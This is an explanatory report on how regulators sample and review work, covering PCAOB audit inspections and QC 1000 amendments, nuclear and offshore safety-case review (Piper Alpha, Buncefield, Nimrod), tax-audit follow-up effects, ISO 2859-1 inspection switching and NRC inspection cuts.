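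The new grading scale could tell readers more about how serious each problem is, but it would also make deficiency rates hard to compare with those from earlier years. The share of "audit failures" could fall below the old Part I.A rate without any improvement in audits. Grading the same files on both scales for a year or two would show how much of any fall was due to the new definition.

Regulators elsewhere also inspect both files and systems. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes an international survey in which audit regulators from 52 jurisdictions reported on the two kinds of inspection separately. The American dispute is mainly about which kind should take priority.

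### What the PCAOB dropped from its quality-control standard

The new inspections depend on QC 1000, a standard for how audit firms run their quality-control systems. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024) approved the original version. Firms covered by the annual requirement must evaluate their systems and send the results to the PCAOB within 60 days of the evaluation date, according to PCAOB guidance.

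The PCAOB (2026) voted on 9 September to cut back QC 1000 before it took effect. Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, reports that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, with the standard due to take effect on 15 December. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, describes QC 1000 as the "foundation" of the chairman's plan. The SEC's vote changed what firms must do but did not settle how inspectors will check them.

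The most disputed change removed the external quality control function. Firms with more than 100 listed clients would have had to appoint at least one independent person to assess the main judgments in their evaluations of their own quality control systems. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that firms said they struggled to find qualified people. They and the US Chamber of Commerce also objected that the PCAOB had not properly raised the idea in its original proposal.

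Logothetis argued that the role would not protect investors reliably, because the firm would choose and pay the person who held it and could remove them, which would give them reason to avoid conflict. Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, replied that an effective system needs some independent challenge. He thought the PCAOB had overstated the cost by comparing the job with a seat on the board of a very large company, and had ignored the growing pressure on audit firms from private equity investors.

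Botic voted for the amendments but was disappointed by this one. The Board had considered keeping the role at the five firms with more than 500 listed clients, and he doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for those firms.

Logothetis's concern about independence is reasonable, but the Gujarat reform addressed the same problem by changing who appointed and paid the auditors. The PCAOB could likewise have chosen the external reviewers and had firms pay into a common fund. Logothetis said that independent control over appointment and pay would raise practical and institutional difficulties at private firms. Logothetis also said that firms can still hire an outside reviewer voluntarily, but the firms that most need one are probably the least likely to do so.

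Several smaller amendments also affect what an inspector can learn:

- A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to consider whether other audits share it only if the deficiency undermined, or could undermine, the auditor's conclusion. Under the original version, lesser deficiencies also triggered this search, which might have exposed a bad habit early.
- A firm can count other safeguards against the same risk when it decides whether its system has a deficiency. This is reasonable if the other safeguards work, which somebody has to test.
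- Firms must keep records of their systems for five years instead of seven, which still covers a full three-year inspection cycle.
- Each firm can choose the date of its annual evaluation, which the original standard fixed at 30 September.

The date on which a firm evaluates its system affects how soon inspectors can test its claims. In an example from PCAOB staff, inspectors stop gathering evidence at the end of August. A firm that evaluates its system at the end of March must report by 30 May, so inspectors can test its claims that summer. A firm that chooses the end of September reports in late November, so inspectors can't test its claims until the next inspection.

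CAQ's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on QC 1000 Targeted Amendments* (2026) supports the changes on the grounds that unclear or impractical requirements can take resources away from work that improves audits. Senator Elizabeth Warren, by contrast, has urged the PCAOB to strengthen its standards, inspections and enforcement, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). Without the external reviewers, outside scrutiny of what large firms report about their own systems depends even more on PCAOB inspectors.

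### Using files to test the system

An inspector can use a few files to check whether the system's reports are true. Re-examining a random sample of cleared items exposes reviewers' blind spots, and the same method works on a firm's internal inspections. The outside inspector should not see the internal inspectors' notes, because the notes might influence the result.

Suppose internal inspectors find serious faults in five of 100 audits, and an outside inspector then finds faults in six of 30 audits they cleared. The true fault rate is probably near 24%, though it could be from about 14% to 39%. A regulator should not use the firm's reported 5% to decide how often to inspect it.

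An outside inspector needs far fewer files to refute a firm's claim than to confirm it. If a firm says that at most 2% of the audits it clears have serious faults, and the inspector finds such faults in two out of five, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a result that bad would occur only about 0.4% of the time if it were true. To confirm the claim with 95% confidence, the inspector would need to review about 149 cleared audits from a large firm and find no serious faults. An inspector who can open only a handful of files should therefore ask the firm for specific claims about its system and try to disprove them.

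The same method works for individual safeguards. If a firm says a second partner reviews every audit before sign-off, the inspector can open a few files and look for dated comments and changes made in response. A signature with no other evidence of review suggests that the partner signed without doing the review.

Some of the files should come from audits the firm's internal inspectors never reviewed. Aobdia and Petacchi found that partners at the largest firms put more effort into audits they expect internal inspectors to pick, so a sample drawn only from internally reviewed audits would make the firm's work look better than it is.

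When the outside inspector finds a faulty file, the next step is to identify which safeguard should have caught the fault and check other files that passed through it. For example, if the second partner approved a revenue test that was plainly too small, the inspector can open other audits the same partner approved. The fault may be a single lapse if those audits are sound, but if they contain the same mistake, the firm needs to recheck everything that partner approved.

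## Reviewing part of a safety case

The parts of a safety case depend on one another, unlike audit files, where a fault in one doesn't affect the others. A single false assumption can therefore defeat an argument in which everything else is true. If a case needs 30 statements to be true and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the argument has a 74% chance of holding.

Testing statements at random is a poor way to protect against this, just as it is a poor way to catch one disastrous item among many. But a written argument shows which statements matter most, whereas there is often no way to tell in advance which file in a pile is the disastrous one.

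### Six statements and time to test three

Suppose a company fills a large petrol tank from a pipeline, and about once a year someone sends more petrol than the tank can hold. The top claim of the company's safety case is that the tank will not overflow. The argument is that it could overflow only if two barriers both failed. An operator watches a gauge and stops the flow when the petrol reaches a mark. If the operator misses it, a switch higher up the tank closes a valve. The evidence is calculations, test results and training records. If each barrier fails one time in 100, and they fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 10,000 years.

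A reviewer lists six statements behind this argument, guesses how likely each is to be false, and works out how likely an overflow would then be:

| Statement | Chance that it is false | Yearly chance of overflow if it is false | The two multiplied, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads correctly | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Operators know when to stop the flow | 20% | 0.1% | 2 |
| The switch works | 10% | 1% | 10 |
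| The valve closes within a minute | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| Petrol arrives no faster than 500 cubic metres an hour | 5% | 100% | 500 |
| No single failure can disable both barriers | 10% | 1% | 10 |

A reviewer with time for three tests should check the flow rate, the possibility of a shared failure, and the switch. The training records are the most likely place to find a fault, but a fault there matters less because the switch is a backup if an operator misses the mark.

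Both barriers depend on the flow rate. The operator's mark leaves room for 45 cubic metres, and operators take up to four minutes to stop the flow. The switch leaves room for 10 cubic metres, and the valve takes a minute to close. At 500 cubic metres an hour, 33 cubic metres arrive in four minutes and 8 in one minute, so both amounts fit. At 700, the amounts are 47 and almost 12, so neither fits, and the tank can overflow even if the operators and equipment perform exactly as the case describes.

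The percentages are guesses, but the first choice does not depend much on them. The flow rate would still come first even if the reviewer thought it had only a 0.2% chance of being wrong.

This method can only rank the statements on the list. The case might leave out what happens while the switch is away for repair, and no sample of its statements would include that. Before reading the company's answer, the reviewer should therefore write down how the tank might overflow.

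A real tank overflowed in a similar way at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. Investigators found that its gauge had stuck. Its separate high-level switch could not work because it lacked the padlock that should have held its test lever in position. Someone who understood the switch had to look at it to find this fault, because confirming on paper that the tank had a switch would not have revealed it.

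### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster, which earlier inspections had failed to prevent. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea oil and gas platform and killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump, which leaked.

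Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, reported serious failings in the permit-to-work system, the paperwork that should have warned the night shift, in *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990). A government inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the disaster. Cullen accepted that inspectors work by sampling, but still judged their visits too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

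Cullen recommended that the operator of each installation examine its major hazards systematically and submit a safety case to the regulator for acceptance. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. He also wanted to move offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991.

Operators should learn something by writing a safety case. In his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen wrote that safety case regimes should "encourage people to think as actively as they can to ...". The nuclear regulator, ONR, quotes him in *Safety cases*, the guide it issued to its inspectors in June 2026.

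### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

A nuclear safety case can run to many volumes, with an overall report at the top and layers of analyses, test results and operating records below. ONR expects to be able to trace each claim through the argument to the evidence. A claim might be that nuclear fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and anticipated faults. Operators do not have to use any particular diagram or notation.

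ONR inspectors narrow their work in two steps, which ONR's *Risk-informed and targeted engagements (RITE)* (2024) calls targeting and sampling. Targeting means choosing an area, usually because the risks are serious, the operator controls them poorly, or ONR needs to find out whether the operator is complying with the law. Sampling means choosing which evidence to examine within that area. At the fuel depot, choosing the tank over the loading bay would be targeting, and testing three of the six statements would be sampling.

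ONR accepts that sampling can leave shortfalls undiscovered. Inspectors must record why they chose a sample. If the reasons are sound and the evidence shows good compliance, they need not widen the sample just to keep looking for faults. A colleague can later use the recorded reasons to judge whether the inspector chose an important claim or merely a convenient one.

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) calls the main technique "deep thin slice" sampling, also known as a vertical slice. The inspector first reads broadly across the highest-level claims and arguments, then takes most samples from areas that are especially important, new or uncertain, and a few from less important ones. In each slice, the inspector follows one narrow topic through several layers of references until reaching the technical basis of the claim, and preferably the plant itself.

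For the petrol tank, a slice through the claim about the switch might go like this:

1. Read the calculation that sets the height of the switch, and note that it relies on the valve closing within a minute.
2. Find the test behind that figure, and check that it used the same type of valve at full flow.
3. Read the maintenance records to see whether the valve still closes that quickly.
4. Go to the tank, identify the valve and watch a test.

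A reviewer who spent the same time confirming that each of the six statements had a supporting document would cover more of the case, but could easily accept a genuine test certificate for the wrong valve.

Dallas advises that three or four samples are enough for most inspections. The inspector should normally choose them and, if time is short, should take fewer samples rather than examine each less closely. Depth suits safety cases better than journals, where long reviews of a few papers missed too many visible faults to be worthwhile. In a safety case, the most important faults are often hidden several references down, and one team usually uses the same methods throughout the document. An inspector who finds that engineers used out-of-date test results in one place has reason to suspect that they did so elsewhere.

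Dallas's guidance advises inspectors that a weakness is very unlikely to be isolated. After finding one, they should take further samples and check them only for that weakness, which is much quicker than repeating the full examination.

Reviewing three or four slices of a safety case is more likely to expose a bad habit than a single mistake. If a bad habit affects half of the operator's work, four randomly chosen slices, perfectly examined, have a 94% chance of including an example. If it affects a tenth, the chance is 34%. The inspector will probably miss a one-off error, such as the wrong flow rate, unless they specifically look for assumptions on which several barriers depend.

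Dallas also tells inspectors to work out what a submission should contain before they read much of it. Omissions are often the most serious shortcomings, and the text may give no hint of them. Reviewers can also miss things where their specialties overlap. If the electrical and mechanical specialists each assume the other will check the valve's power supply, nobody checks it. Specialists should therefore agree at the start who covers each area of overlap.

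Inspectors who ask for evidence sometimes receive only a spoken assurance. They can accept one on a minor point, such as one the safety case doesn't depend on, and they should record who gave it. If the point is central, the operator has to produce the evidence, even if that means repeating the original work.

Inspectors grade a safety case green, amber or red based on what the operator formally submitted, ignoring any improvements that ONR prompted afterwards. This makes the grade more useful. If a case became sound only because inspectors corrected the parts they sampled, the parts they didn't sample probably have similar faults.

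### Checking the plant against the case

A safety case can be convincing even when it no longer matches the plant. ONR tests for this with system-based inspections, in which a small team takes one safety system, such as the equipment that cools a reactor, and checks whether staff run and maintain it as the safety case requires. Each inspection covers training, operating limits, written instructions, safety devices, maintenance and leaks.

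The team must decide yes or no whether the system can do its job, so inspectors can't avoid the question by recording only minor findings. They may find several shortcomings and still decide that it can. For example, under ONR's *Guidance for Inspection Strategy Planning and Recording* (2022), an operator's lapsed training certificate need not count against the system if the inspector judges that the operator still has the necessary skill.

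That guide estimates that a higher-hazard site has roughly 15 to 25 key systems and suggests re-inspecting each one after about five years. A site with 20 systems would then have four such inspections a year. Each inspection typically takes two or three days at a reactor or a complex chemical plant, so inspectors would spend 8 to 12 days a year on site for them. ONR does not require that frequency, and its later inspection guide sets no minimum for compliance inspections.

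System-based inspections are not meant to challenge whether the safety case is right, although inspectors should tell the operator if they notice a flaw in it. A system can therefore pass inspection even when the safety case is wrong. At the fuel depot, the system would pass if the switch was at the specified height, the valve closed within a minute and staff knew their instructions, even if the pipeline had started delivering 700 cubic metres an hour, more than the safety case assumed.

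Operators can narrow the gap by turning important assumptions into operating limits, which ONR expects a safety case to identify. If the depot had a written limit of 500 cubic metres an hour and a log of the actual flow, an inspector could find the breach in minutes without redoing the calculation.

For a system-based inspection, ONR confirms the date and the system eight weeks ahead, and the team sends the operator its plan two weeks ahead. The operator can use this time to gather records and make the right staff available, but also to catch up on overdue tests. Inspectors should therefore check records from well before the notice went out, as well as the condition of the equipment on the day.

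The operator must also review the whole case, normally at least every ten years. It must compare the plant with current standards, look for ageing and plan any improvements. ONR may assess the review, and usually aims to announce its view about a year after receiving it. Because a false assumption could otherwise remain for ten years, operators are also supposed to update the case whenever they change the plant. ONR warns inspectors to look for cases that leave out the combined effect of many modifications, a problem that contributed to the loss of a British military aircraft.

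### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review led for the government by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct in a compartment beside a fuel tank. The compartment had no fire detector or extinguisher. The danger had grown over decades, as engineers added to the original duct and later equipped the aircraft for refuelling in flight.

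Three organisations produced the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, in which it was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft was the customer and dealt with the remaining hazards in a third phase. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had rushed the work and made many errors. The company left 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30% "unclassified" (not rated for risk). The fire hazard from the hot duct was both open and unclassified. According to the review, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

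The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project without enough supervision, and accepted the work. It later rated the fire hazard as tolerable, but Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which he believed should have been a warning.

QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, unlike the Boeing employees who certified their own employer's aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ still failed as an independent adviser. It never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed person to a crucial handover meeting, did not read BAE Systems' reports, and asked no searching questions. It then supported the decision to sign off the work.

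QinetiQ could have discovered that the safety case was unfinished by reading a few entries, without rare expertise. Its review had a sensitivity close to zero because it did not read the documents. If 40% of the hazards were open, a reviewer who read five entries at random had a 92% chance of seeing at least one open hazard, and reading ten would have raised the chance to over 99%. Finding one would not have revealed the danger from the duct, but it would have given the reviewer a reason to ask for a list of all the open hazards, which included the duct.

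The main cause, in Haddon-Cave's account, was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork to complete and had no strong reason to pursue an open hazard.

Several other features of the process made the faults harder to catch. ONR reproduces the review's list of common shortcomings as a warning to nuclear inspectors:

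- The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had too little part in the work. Staff at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, did not even know that the original safety case existed.
- Few people could read the case and object to it, because it was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.
- Auditors of safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. An auditor who confirms that an independent adviser attended a meeting learns nothing about whether the adviser had read the reports.
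- Analysts of old aircraft tended to rely on the original design and ignore wear, maintenance problems and age.

The same guide lists seven "traps" described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is an imbalance of skills, where an organisation has people who can write a safety case but too few who can challenge its assumptions. Involving challengers earlier may help. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Guidance on producing an ISA plan for assessing a safety case* recommends that independent safety assessors take part during design and development, because what they learn may support or refute the case's claims. But an assessor who helps to shape a design may become reluctant to criticise it.

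Whoever hires an independent adviser can test the adviser's work with little effort by asking which claims the adviser tried to disprove, which original records they opened and what would have changed their mind. An adviser who had not read the reports would struggle to answer.

### Accepted cases and neglected equipment

Nimrod was one aircraft type, and a crash inquiry inevitably studies a failure. An HSE inspection programme, Key Programme 3 (KP3), gives a wider picture. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors checked whether offshore operators were maintaining the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. They visited nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the British total. By then, every operator needed an accepted safety case to run an installation.

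HSE's *Key Programme 3: Asset Integrity Programme* (2007) reports on inspections that covered maintenance records, the physical condition of the plant and tests of safety equipment. Inspectors gave each part of the operator's performance a traffic-light grade. Performance varied widely between companies, and even between installations run by the same company. On some installations, operators had let overdue maintenance of safety-critical equipment build up and the plant was in poor condition. Many senior managers did not understand how this affected the risk of a major accident.

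A claim that the fire pumps will start when needed may be true when the regulator accepts it, but it stays true only while someone maintains the pumps. The regulator could reread the accepted documents every year without noticing that maintenance had slipped.

HSE chose the installations deliberately, so the share with problems isn't a reliable estimate of the share across the industry. But the programme covered too much of the industry for a few unlucky choices to explain its findings. All the installations had safety cases, so KP3 cannot show whether they would have been in better or worse condition without safety cases.

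### Arguing that a system is safe

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias. They tend to notice evidence that supports their case and overlook evidence that doesn't. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod case fits her argument, since those involved began with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

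Leveson also complained that there was little evidence on whether safety cases work. Most publications explained how to write one or offered an opinion, and few evaluated the results.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, found a similar lack of evidence for methods that calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), they report that supporters of these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. They also showed that the methods could give implausible answers. The figures for the petrol tank should be treated with the same suspicion. They help a reviewer decide where to look first, but nobody should add them up to conclude that the tank is safe.

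One reply to Leveson is to write the doubts into the argument. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence for it might not be good enough. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, propose that authors list the defeaters and that readers gain confidence only as the authors eliminate them. They distinguish three kinds, which for the claim that the switch works might be:

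| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The switch has jammed |
| Undermining | The evidence | The test record belongs to a different switch |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The tester pressed a button, which does not show that rising petrol would trigger the switch |

*Assurance 2.0* (Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, 2020) similarly requires safety case authors to search for defeaters and record how they answered them.

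A list of answered defeaters helps a reviewer who has little time, because it shows where the authors saw weaknesses. The reviewer can pick an important defeater and test the answer to it. The authors may have listed only the doubts they could easily answer, so the reviewer should also write their own list before reading the authors' list. If the authors' list includes six of the reviewer's ten serious defeaters, then by a capture-recapture estimate the authors found about 60% of the serious defeaters that people like them and the reviewer would think of.

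ONR requires a balanced case. It expects authors to point out weaknesses, uncertainty and optimism themselves, and warns inspectors about a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties or argue them away. In the 2026 guide, ONR also asks operators to disclose where they used artificial intelligence to draft a case, build its arguments or carry out safety analysis, and to check that the results are fit for purpose. An operator can now produce a fluent argument with little thought, so fluency is even weaker evidence that anyone has considered the hazards.

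Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases after Nimrod, but he recommended calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. British nuclear regulation is also moving towards simpler cases. According to the Nuclear Industry Association (2026), a taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister found the system too complex, and ONR is revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases, with the final version due in December 2026. Removing repetition should make it easier for a reviewer to find the claims that matter, but vertical slices would be impossible without the detailed evidence.

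Most of the evidence on safety cases comes from inquiries and inspection programmes like these. An inquiry can trace how a false claim got past several reviewers, but because it starts from an accident, it cannot show how often reviewers let such claims through or how many accidents they prevented. Comparing the years before and after a reform is also unreliable, because other things may change at the same time. After Piper Alpha, Britain changed the offshore regulator as well as the rules, while operators spent heavily on safety equipment. The available evidence supports the conclusion that an accepted case can be badly wrong, and that an independent reviewer who does not examine the evidence behind it provides little protection, but it cannot establish how much safer a plant becomes when its operator is required to write a case.

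Different ways of reviewing a case would be easier to compare. A regulator could plant false assumptions in copies of an old safety case, give half of its reviewers time to examine three vertical slices and the other half the same time to read broadly, and count how many each group found.

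## Acting on results and changing the rate of review

Somebody has to act on the result of every review, whether of a paper, an audit file or part of a safety case. That person may also be tempted by the result to change how often reviews take place.

### After a finding

Suppose reviewers open 20 of an organisation's 400 files at random and find one serious fault. Correcting only that file would probably leave most of the serious faults in place. The next step is to find the cause and search every file that shares it. If the fault came from a spreadsheet that staff used in 35 files, checking those files for it might take 15 minutes each, or about nine hours in total.

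If nobody can identify a cause, the reviewers should enlarge the sample. They could open another 40 files at random and treat the whole system as unsound if three or more of those are faulty. When 15% of files are faulty, reviewers using this rule reach the right conclusion about 91% of the time. When only 2% are faulty, they raise a false alarm less than 2% of the time. In that case, they also stop after the first 20 files two-thirds of the time. They should leave files from the targeted search out of this count, because those were more likely to be faulty.

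Some time later, someone other than the person who made the repair should check it. If a fifth of repairs have failed, checking ten gives an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. An improved figure is not enough to show that a repair worked. Power Magazine reported that when American nuclear plants wanted their regulator to stop following up certain problems sooner, the regulator's staff warned that a performance indicator could return to normal without the plant correcting anything.

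A fault that comes back after a confirmed repair deserves a stronger response than a new one, because either the repair did not work or the organisation did not keep it up. The response can be a larger penalty, more frequent reviews or both. A fault the organisation itself reports should lead to a repair and a check but not the same escalation, or people will stop reporting.

### What a clean result permits

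A clean review is evidence about the item reviewed, on the day of the review, and about the kinds of fault the reviewer could notice. It is weak evidence about the rest of the organisation. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of being poor, with faults in 30% of its files, and is otherwise good, with faults in 5%. If a reviewer who notices 60% of faults opens one file and finds nothing, the chance that the team is poor falls only to about 17%.

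Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) describes a study by Daniel Aobdia, who used the PCAOB's confidential inspection data for 2003 to 2013 and the hours that staff at the eight largest audit firms recorded from 2008. After inspectors found a serious deficiency in an audit, the firm spent 9% more hours on that client the next year than on clients whose audits had not been inspected, and partners spent 20% more. Two years later, the client was less likely to have to restate its accounts.

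About 72% of inspected audits passed. After a pass, audit quality fell the next year and hours fell the year after. Aobdia suggests that auditors relax because a pass makes another inspection of the same client less likely, and because they may decide they had been doing more work than necessary. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients pay for better work.

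Some of this may be regression to the mean. Inspectors are more likely to fault an audit in an unusually bad year and pass it in an unusually good one, so the next year would look more ordinary even if nobody reacted. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain why auditors also worked longer on uninspected audits when inspectors had faulted another audit by the same partner or office. Aobdia thinks the net effect of inspections is positive, and suggests more random selection to stop firms from relaxing.

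The same thing happens inside audit firms, where partners put extra effort into the audits they expect their own firm's inspectors to pick. In *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality*, Aobdia and Petacchi report that this extra effort makes a good rating more likely, and that the team returns to its earlier level of effort after getting one. After a bad rating, the team works harder on that client in later years. The client's accounts improve as a result, but only at firms whose internal inspection programme the PCAOB has not judged deficient. Extra hours therefore seem to help only when the inspectors have identified the right problems.

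### How long one review lasts

Tax offices can measure how long the effect of an audit lasts, because the same people file a return every year. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw) studied a British programme that audited more than 53,000 tax returns at random. Audited taxpayers reported more tax than comparable people for about five years afterwards. Between 60% and 65% of the revenue from an audit came from this later change in reporting, so a tax office that counts only the money the audit itself recovers misses more than half of the revenue.

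Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour after an audit, and the effect lasted longer for stable kinds of income. The researchers attribute this to the information an audit gives the tax office. Once the office knows what someone earns from a steady source, it would find a sudden drop in the reported amount suspicious, but information about earnings that vary from year to year soon goes out of date and becomes useless. By the same logic, each review should have a longer effect if the reviewer keeps good records of what the team was doing at the time.

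*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found a similar difference in the United States by following taxpayers' returns after random federal tax audits. Reported wages rose a little and stayed higher. Self-employed people, who can hide income more easily, reported much more right after an audit, but this effect soon faded. An earlier study by the same researchers found that companies avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit, as if they expected the next one to be some years away, and then pulled back sharply.

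A clean audit may even reduce later compliance. Beer, Kasper and colleagues, in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* (2020), estimate that self-employed Americans who did not have to pay more tax after an audit reported about 15% less income the next year than they otherwise would have, while those who had to pay more reported 64% more. The tax agency had not chosen these people at random, so the British finding that people with correct returns did not react is more reliable. But the American result resembles Aobdia's, and both concern cases selected by risk, which is how most reviewers choose what to check.

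Laboratory experiments show one reason for such a drop. Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2009), in *Sequences of Audits, Tax Compliance, and Taxpaying Strategies*, had volunteers earn money and declare it for tax over many rounds, and audited them occasionally. Compliance fell right after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice. The volunteers seem to have misjudged the odds in the same way. The stakes were small, and the audits revealed nothing that could be used against anyone later, so the drop may be smaller outside the laboratory. An organisation can counter the belief by sometimes reviewing a team again within weeks.

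### Letting the record set the rate

Manufacturers have long used fixed rules to raise and lower the rate of checking. *ISO 2859-1*, an international standard for inspecting batches of goods, or "lots", sets rules for normal, tightened and reduced inspection. For lots of about 1,000 items and a quality limit of 1% faulty, the inspector normally tests 80 items and accepts the lot if no more than two are faulty. Under tightened inspection, the inspector tests the same number but accepts the lot only if no more than one is faulty. Under reduced inspection, the inspector tests 32 items.

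To move from normal to reduced inspection, a supplier needs a score of 30. In this example, each lot with no more than one faulty item adds three points, and any other result sets the score back to zero. A supplier's record might go like this:

| Lots | Faulty items in the sample | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Accepted; score 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Rejected; score 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Accepted; score 3 |
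| 4 | 4 | Rejected; two rejections within five lots bring tightened inspection |
| 5 | 2 | Rejected, though it would have passed under normal inspection |
| 6–10 | 0 or 1 each | Accepted; five in a row bring back normal inspection |
| 11–20 | 0 or 1 each | Accepted; score 30 allows reduced inspection |
| 21–23 | 0 each | Accepted, with 32 items tested per lot |
| 24 | 3 | Rejected; normal inspection returns at once |

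Reduced inspection also requires steady production and the consent of whoever is in charge of inspections. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting lots on this basis until the supplier improves its process.

The supplier needs ten good lots to earn a lower rate and loses it after one bad lot. This protects the buyer, because a decline in quality takes longer to show up in smaller samples. The rule also separates good suppliers from bad ones quite well. If 0.25% of a supplier's items are faulty, there is an 84% chance that its next ten lots will all count as good. At 1% the chance is 12%, and at 3% it is close to zero.

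Anyone who copies the rule also needs to copy the amount of evidence it requires. A supplier earns reduced inspection only after inspectors have tested at least 800 items. Ten clean reviews of single files are much weaker evidence. If a tenth of the files were faulty, even reviewers who caught every fault would see ten clean files in a row 35% of the time.

The standard treats past results as information about quality, while Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) uses them as an incentive. Harrington wanted to explain why most American firms seemed to obey pollution rules even though regulators rarely inspected or fined them. In his model, the regulator inspects an ordinary group of firms rarely and a target group often. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to the target group, and it may be allowed back after passing an inspection there.

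Suppose cheating earns a firm 1 a month, inspections always detect it, and the only penalty is losing that month's gain. Inspectors visit 5% of the ordinary group and half of the target group each month. A firm that always cheats in the target group keeps 0.5 a month on average. If it complies there instead, it passes an inspection after about two months and returns to the ordinary group, where it can cheat for 20 months on average before it is caught again. It then earns about 0.86 a month over the whole cycle. The firm therefore complies in the target group even without a fine, because complying returns it to the ordinary group.

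But this firm cheats in 20 months out of 22. If release is slower, so that only one in five firms that pass an inspection may leave, the average stay rises to ten months and the firm complies a third of the time. It still has no reason to comply in the ordinary group, because the worst that can happen is that it has to comply for a while.

The threat of being moved into the target group deters other teams from cheating only if a first offence carries a penalty or membership is itself a burden. At a review rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 50%, a penalty of 19 times the gain from cheating is enough. If the largest possible fine is 9 times the gain, ten compulsory extra reviews can make up the difference, provided that each takes up as much of the team's time as cheating would have saved. With 100 teams, two of them under constant review, this scheme takes about 12 reviews per period, compared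 with 20 if every team were reviewed at the same rate and faced the same fine.

These savings disappear if many teams offend at once, because reviewers then cannot keep up with the target group and the threat is no longer effective. Reviewers who wrongly find fault with an honest team would also subject it to ten pointless reviews.

### The cut in American reactor inspections

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now cutting its reviews across a whole industry. Since 2000, its Reactor Oversight Process has combined baseline inspections at every plant with extra ones for plants that do badly. Inspectors grade findings by colour, from green for very low safety significance through white and yellow to red. The NRC then uses the more serious results to set how much extra oversight a plant gets, under a framework called the Action Matrix that works rather like Harrington's two groups.

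The first change took effect in July 2025, when the staff told inspectors to examine the minimum number of samples that each procedure allows, instead of a typical number between the minimum and the maximum. In February 2026 the staff proposed much larger changes in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The figures below are hours of direct inspection a year at a typical site with two reactors, and they include the 2025 change:

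| Area | Early 2025 | Staff proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, problem resolution and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved most of this on 25 March 2026 but changed two parts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had wanted to drop a regular team inspection of how well each plant finds and corrects its own problems. The commissioners kept it, but every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four and a narrower scope. The staff had also proposed cutting engineering inspections from 280 to 175 hours a year, with a visit every year. The commissioners approved the 175-hour visit, but only once every three years.

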